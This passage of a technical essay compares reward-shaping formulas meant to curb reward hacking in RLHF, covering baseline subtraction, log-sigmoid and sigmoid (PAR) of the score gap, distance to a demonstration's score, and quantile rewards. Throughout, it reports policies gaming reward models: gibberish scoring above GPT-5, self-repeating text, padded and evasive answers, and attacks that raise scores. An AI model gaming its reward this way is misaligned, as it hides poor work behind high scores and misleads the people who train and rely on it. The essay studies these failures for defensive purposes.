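| Sigmoid of the gap, sigmoid(g) | 0.007 | 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.9999999 |
| Minus the squared gap, −g² | −25 | 0 | −25 | −256 |

A gap of 16 is about the average by which attack A's gibberish outscored GPT-5's answers in Zhang and colleagues' results. The arbitrary constant for each prompt cancels in all four formulas. The plain gap has no upper limit, while the two sigmoid formulas flatten out above the reference. The squared gap penalizes an answer as much for scoring above the reference as for scoring the same amount below it.

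### Subtracting the score of a baseline

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, draw up to five responses to each prompt from the supervised model before reinforcement learning begins. The policy's reward is then

r(x, y) − average score of the baseline responses to x.

Subtracting the reference's score shifts the reward by the same amount for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't change the policy that training aims at, though it can make training less noisy. When Wang and colleagues tested subtraction alone, it performed no differently from raw scores.

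Shen and colleagues found an improvement over plain PPO. GPT-4 compared the two policies' responses to about 100 prompts per task, and three people settled the cases where its judgments were tied or inconsistent. On prompts testing harmlessness, the new policy won 32.4% of comparisons, lost 14.7% and tied the rest. The standard error of that 17.7-point margin is nearly 7 points, so the improvement is probably real but could be small. The paper gives two different results for helpfulness, and its percentages for summarisation add up to 103%.

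Part of the improvement may come from how Shen and colleagues rescale the gaps. To keep rewards at their original size, they multiply each gap by the average raw score divided by the average gap. This makes the rewards depend again on the arbitrary constant in the raw scores. If raw scores average 2 and gaps average 0.5, the multiplier is 4. Adding 100 to every raw score would leave the gaps unchanged but raise the multiplier to 204, making the KL penalty 51 times weaker relative to the reward.

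Shen and colleagues also argue that subtraction protects against a noisy reward model. For scores of 0 or 1, they derive an expected gap proportional to 1 − c₀ − c₁, where c₀ is the chance that a bad response scores 1 and c₁ is the chance that a good response scores 0. This factor is 0.8 when both error rates are 10% but 0.2 when both are 40%, so the reward model has less influence on prompts where it is unreliable. However, differences between raw scores shrink by the same factor without subtraction. Shen and colleagues also assume that errors are random, but a policy that hacks the reward has learned which bad responses score well.

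### The log-sigmoid of the gap

Wang and colleagues wanted improvements to an already good answer to count for less. They derived their formula as follows:

1. Call a response good if a person would prefer it to the reference. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability of this is sigmoid(g).
2. Aim for a policy that writes what the supervised model would write, given that the response is good. By Bayes' rule, each response's probability is then proportional to the supervised model's probability × sigmoid(g). Raising sigmoid(g) to the power 1/β controls the strength of the change.
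3. Under a KL penalty with weight β, the best policy for any reward u gives each response a probability proportional to the supervised model's probability × e^(u/β).
4. The two expressions match if u = log sigmoid(g).

The two responses would beat a good reference with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999. With β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10, the ratio of their odds of beating the reference. Training on the log-sigmoid multiplies it by the ratio of their probabilities of beating the reference, 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01.

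When a response scores well below the reference, the log-sigmoid rises almost one for one with the raw score. Training therefore concentrates on prompts where the policy still scores below the reference.

If the reference's score is too low, the reward flattens out while the responses are still mediocre. The formula behaves like subtraction and hardly changes anything if the score is too high. Wang and colleagues wanted a score that represents a good response, that the policy can reach, and that falls where the reward model's predictions are still meaningful. For helpfulness, they chose the 85th percentile of the supervised model's scores on the same prompt. About one in seven of the supervised model's responses scores higher, so the policy can reach this level with ordinary text.

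To estimate the percentile, they drew 64 responses per prompt and trained two small predictors, one for the mean score on a prompt and one for the standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the 85th percentile is

predicted mean + 1.04 × predicted standard deviation.

This reference is only a score, so there is no answer to read and check for quality. On a prompt that the supervised model handles badly, the 85th-percentile score may belong to a poor answer. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues instead used written reference answers, which were variations on "I can't answer that".

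They also tried a fixed reference score of 0 for every prompt, which did worse than raw scores. This is to be expected, because 0 is arbitrary and may be far too high for one prompt and far too low for another.

The log-sigmoid also helps when a developer combines two reward models, because a very high score on one can no longer make up for a poor score on the other. Suppose one response beats the references for helpfulness and harmlessness with probability 0.9 each, while another beats them with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw gaps add up to the same total. Adding the log-sigmoids is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the balanced response and 0.45 for the other.

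In Wang and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with the log-sigmoid beat those trained on raw scores at every level of KL divergence, as judged by both a larger reward model and a version of PaLM 2. However, the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the one used to train the policies. The log-sigmoid policies were also less prone to format answers as lists or tell people to consult a doctor, therapist or lawyer, both of which earned higher scores from the reward model.

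### The sigmoid of the gap

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, drop the logarithm. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), gives the policy

average of sigmoid(r(x, y) − r(x, reference)) over several references,

with samples from the supervised model as the references. This is the soft win rate against the supervised model. It always lies between 0 and 1, and it rises fastest at a gap of zero, which is roughly where training starts.

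A bounded reward makes PPO more stable. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, and updates the policy according to how far the actual reward differs from the prediction. Very large rewards are hard to predict, so the updates become erratic. Leaving aside the KL penalty, a single reward between 0 and 1 at the end of a response can't have a variance above 0.25. Fu and colleagues prove a much looser bound of 1/(1 − γ)² on the variance of the total reward, where γ is the discount on later rewards. With their setting of γ = 0.999, that bound is one million, which is too loose to explain much of the stability.

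Fu and colleagues compared several formulas by using each to train Gemma2-2B, a small open model, for one pass through about 33,000 prompts. They then used DeepSeek-V3 to compare each resulting model's answers to the AlpacaEval 2.0 prompts with the supervised model's.

| Reward in training | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Log-sigmoid, with the 85th percentile as reference | 47.6% |
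| Min-max scaling | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

The policy trained on raw scores lost almost every comparison with the model it started from, even though its reward model score kept rising. When asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, a policy trained this way wrote about "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "captivating cosmic threads".

This result is from the end of the run. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR has only a limited effect on a run's best checkpoint, so a developer who had stopped the raw-score run in time would have seen a much smaller difference. PAR mainly helps by making it matter less when training stops.

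The log-sigmoid did better than raw scores but still lost slightly more often than it won, which is a weaker result than Wang and colleagues reported. One possible reason is that it limits rewards only from above. A response 20 points below the reference still gets a reward of about −20, which may destabilize the critic's training.

Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest score so far and divides by the range of scores so far. It doesn't need a reference, and it came within 3.8 points of PAR. If the two results were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 2.3 points, so one epoch doesn't clearly separate them. The second epoch is stronger evidence for PAR, because the win rate under min-max scaling fell while PAR's held up. Another weakness of min-max scaling is that each new record score raises the top of the range, so a policy can keep earning more by breaking records.

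Two simpler limits also reduced reward hacking. One capped raw scores at 5, and the other raised the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1. The policy trained with the larger penalty got about the same reward model score as the one trained with PAR, but had a lower win rate.

Like Wang and colleagues, Fu and colleagues found that the reference was essential. Taking the sigmoid of the raw score without first subtracting the reference's score did much worse. A single reference per prompt worked about as well as ten. Shen and colleagues had seen the margin on helpfulness grow from 2.9 points with one baseline sample to 18.5 with five, but the margin on harmlessness was 15.7 with one sample, 11.7 with three and 17.7 with five. With 100 prompts per task, much of that variation could be noise. In theory, the number of samples should matter less for subtraction than for PAR, because subtracting even a badly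 estimated baseline doesn't change the policy that training aims at.

### Where the cap takes effect

The sigmoid flattens gradually, and Fu and colleagues' own data suggest it flattens too late. Early in training, the reward model's predicted probability that the policy would beat the supervised model closely matched the policy's win rate as judged by DeepSeek-V3. Once the prediction passed about 0.8, the win rate began to fall.

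If every response had the same gap, a prediction of 0.8 would correspond to a gap of only 1.4. At that gap, the sigmoid's slope is still 64% of its maximum, so PAR continues to reward higher scores in the range where they no longer mean anything. Unlike raw scores, PAR keeps the policy from going far into that range.

The strength of the incentive also depends on β, which Fu and colleagues set to 0.005 in this experiment. At that setting, the best policy under PAR still favors a response with a gap of 16 over one with a gap of 5, with the ratio of their probabilities about 3.8 times what it is under the supervised model. For the responses with win probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999, the factor is about 6, much larger than the 1.01 in Wang and colleagues' example. But raw scores with the same β would give a factor of more than 10^200 for the same pair.

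The training algorithm can undo the flattening altogether. In a later revision of their paper, Fu and colleagues tested PAR on more models and algorithms, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. With PPO, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero under raw scores but stayed stable under PAR. PAR helped less with GRPO. Llama 3.1 8B's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% under raw scores, and PAR only slowed the decline, with the win rate ending near 62%. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on the labelled pairs without a reward model, reached about 74%. Qwen3-4B showed no sustained hacking with GRPO, and its final win rate was slightly higher under raw scores (84%) than under PAR (81%).

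GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably explains part of this. Suppose a group contains two responses, with gaps of 5 and 16. Their rewards under PAR differ by only 0.007, but GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which turns the rewards into −1 and +1, just as it would with raw scores. In larger groups the cap still has some effect, because it bunches the rewards of the highest-scoring responses together. The PPO runs also normalised their updates, but only after subtracting the KL penalty, so the penalty gained weight as the reward flattened.

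Without that division, a flat reward can stall training. *SHIFT* (2026), a paper on training video models, used networks that distinguish two classes of video as reward models. When their scores were passed through a sigmoid, the values bunched near 0 or 1, the differences within each group almost disappeared, and training effectively stalled. *SHIFT* returned to raw scores and clipped the updates instead. Centring the sigmoid on a reference, which *SHIFT* did not do, would have helped at the start of training but not once most responses scored well above the reference.

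Fu and colleagues also compared GPT-5-nano's judgments with human ones. Two of the paper's authors judged 200 pairs from a PAR run and gave the policy win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%. The sample is small and contains no responses from the raw-score runs, where a judge would be most likely to make mistakes.

### Aiming for a demonstration's score

Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, turn the reference's score into a target. For each prompt they take a demonstration, an example of a good response, and give the policy

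−(r(x, y) − r(x, demonstration))².

The highest possible reward is 0, which a response gets when its score exactly matches the demonstration's. Rita and colleagues saw the method's main advantage as not needing a KL penalty, since finding the right penalty takes many training runs.

They tested it on two tasks where training without restraint had very different results. In one, an Alpaca 7B policy summarised Reddit posts, and the demonstrations were summaries that annotators had preferred to an alternative. In the other, a Llama 2 7B policy continued positive film reviews from their first ten tokens, and the original reviews were the demonstrations. A Llama 2 70B chat model judged whether each response succeeded at the task and whether it read as if a person had written it. The last two columns show the share of yes answers.

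| | Mean score | Success | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: demonstrations | 4.14 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Summaries: no restraint | 5.64 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Summaries: distance rule | 4.17 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Film reviews: demonstrations | 2.01 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Film reviews: no restraint | 2.96 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| Film reviews: KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 2.52 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Film reviews: distance rule | 1.97 | 0.93 | 0.68 |

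The unrestrained summaries scored 1.5 points above the demonstrations with no loss of success or naturalness, and the judge rated them more accurate (1.00 compared with 0.91). The unrestrained film reviews scored less than a point above their demonstrations, but the judge rated only 9% of them as something a person could have written.

The contrast probably arises because the rewards measured different things. The reward model for the summaries was trained on several sets of human preferences, including judgements of Reddit summaries. The reward for the film reviews came from a sentiment classifier, which measures how positive a text is, not how natural it sounds. Under the KL penalty, the reviews scored half a point above the demonstrations and read just as naturally, so even with this classifier, scoring above the reference wasn't in itself a failure.

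The judge's ratings are rough, and Rita and colleagues consider them useful mainly for detecting extreme failures. The naturalness scores of 0.98 for the policy and 0.80 for the demonstrations are hard to take literally, but the drop to 0.09 is large enough to trust.

The distance rule matched the demonstrations' average score on both tasks, and in film reviews it prevented the collapse. In summarisation, where the unrestrained policy hadn't collapsed, the rule didn't make the summaries resemble the demonstrations. The summaries averaged 138 tokens, compared with 40 for the demonstrations and 95 for the unrestrained policy, and the judge called 87% of them verbose, against 41% of the demonstrations. When Rita and colleagues added the demonstration's length as a second target, the average fell to 39 tokens and the share judged verbose fell to 40%, with the other ratings almost unchanged.

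A third experiment shows most clearly that text can match the human score without matching human quality. The reward was the average log-probability per token that a frozen language model gave to the policy's continuation of a Wikipedia article. Human text averaged −1.95. With unrestrained training, the policy reached −0.19 by repeating itself, for example by writing over and over that the design of the Alexander Briggs House "was inspired by the Alexander Briggs House". With the distance rule, it reached −1.94, almost exactly the human figure, but the judge accepted only 33% of its text as human, compared with 73% of the real articles. Adjusting the randomness of the original model's sampling, without any training, also gave 33%.

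### Bad text with a good score

These formulas use no information about a response except its score. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that reward clipping, KL penalties and early stopping limit how much a policy can gain, but can't distinguish a policy that earned its reward from one that hacked it.

Attack A's gibberish, whose gap is about 16, would get 0.9999999 under PAR. An answer that 99% of people would prefer to the reference, and that the reward model scored correctly, would get 0.99. The gibberish still ranks first, but by a much smaller margin. With one reward model, neither the log-sigmoid nor PAR changes the result of best-of-n sampling, because both keep the responses in the same order.

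The distance rule would penalise that gibberish heavily, since a gap of 16 gives −256. But it would give the maximum reward to gibberish that scored the same as the reference. Such text exists, because attack B's average score passed GPT-5's as it rose during training on the Llama reward model. The rule also penalises a much better answer as heavily as a much worse one. A response with a 99% chance of beating the demonstration has a gap of 4.6 and gets −21, the same as a response with a 1% chance.

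Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, found that a policy's true quality could keep changing while its score stayed close to a threshold. They also measured how often a reward model correctly ranked a policy's response against one from the initial model. The reward model was right 75.9% of the time when the response contained only tokens that were plausible given its training data, and 58.1% of the time otherwise. All four formulas start from the gap between two such scores, and for unfamiliar text the sign of that gap is right only slightly more often than chance. Dai and colleagues therefore give unfamiliar tokens the lowest possible value and leave the scores of familiar text unchanged. Retraining the reward model on bad text that scores well also addresses the error directly.

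A cap is more useful together with a KL penalty. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that reshaped rewards alone can't withstand very aggressive optimisation and recommends combining them with limits on how far the policy drifts. For example, if always writing Kwa and colleagues' very improbable string raised the raw score by 40 points, the gain would outweigh the KL penalty at any β below about 0.03. Under PAR, a policy that starts near 0.5 can gain at most another 0.5, so β would have to be below about 0.0004 for the gain to outweigh the penalty.

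Readable reward hacking requires much less KL divergence. At β = 0.005, a rise in PAR reward from 0.5 to 0.99 offsets the penalty for a KL divergence of up to 98, which is more than enough to allow padding and evasion. In one of Fu and colleagues' examples from a raw-score run, a user asked how the price of a Caribbean trip compared with that of a trip to Las Vegas. The policy praised Caribbean beaches and resorts at length without comparing the prices. If the reward model prefers such an answer to the reference, PAR will reward it too.

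Some newer methods use the supervised model's whole range of scores as the reference. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces a response's score with the share of the supervised model's samples that score no higher. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) estimates this share from a fixed bank of samples and uses it to train for the best of several responses. Stretching or squeezing the reward model's scale then has no effect, and two responses that beat every sample in the bank get the same reward, even if one has a gap of 5 and the other a gap of 16.

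This also gives a strict limit on what training aims for. The supervised model's own quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so with a KL penalty the best policy makes its top-scoring responses at most

e^(1/β) / (β × (e^(1/β) − 1))

times as likely as before, which is about 10 for β = 0.1. Gibberish that the supervised model would almost never write therefore stays extremely rare, however high its score. The same limit applies to a brilliant answer that the supervised model would almost never write.
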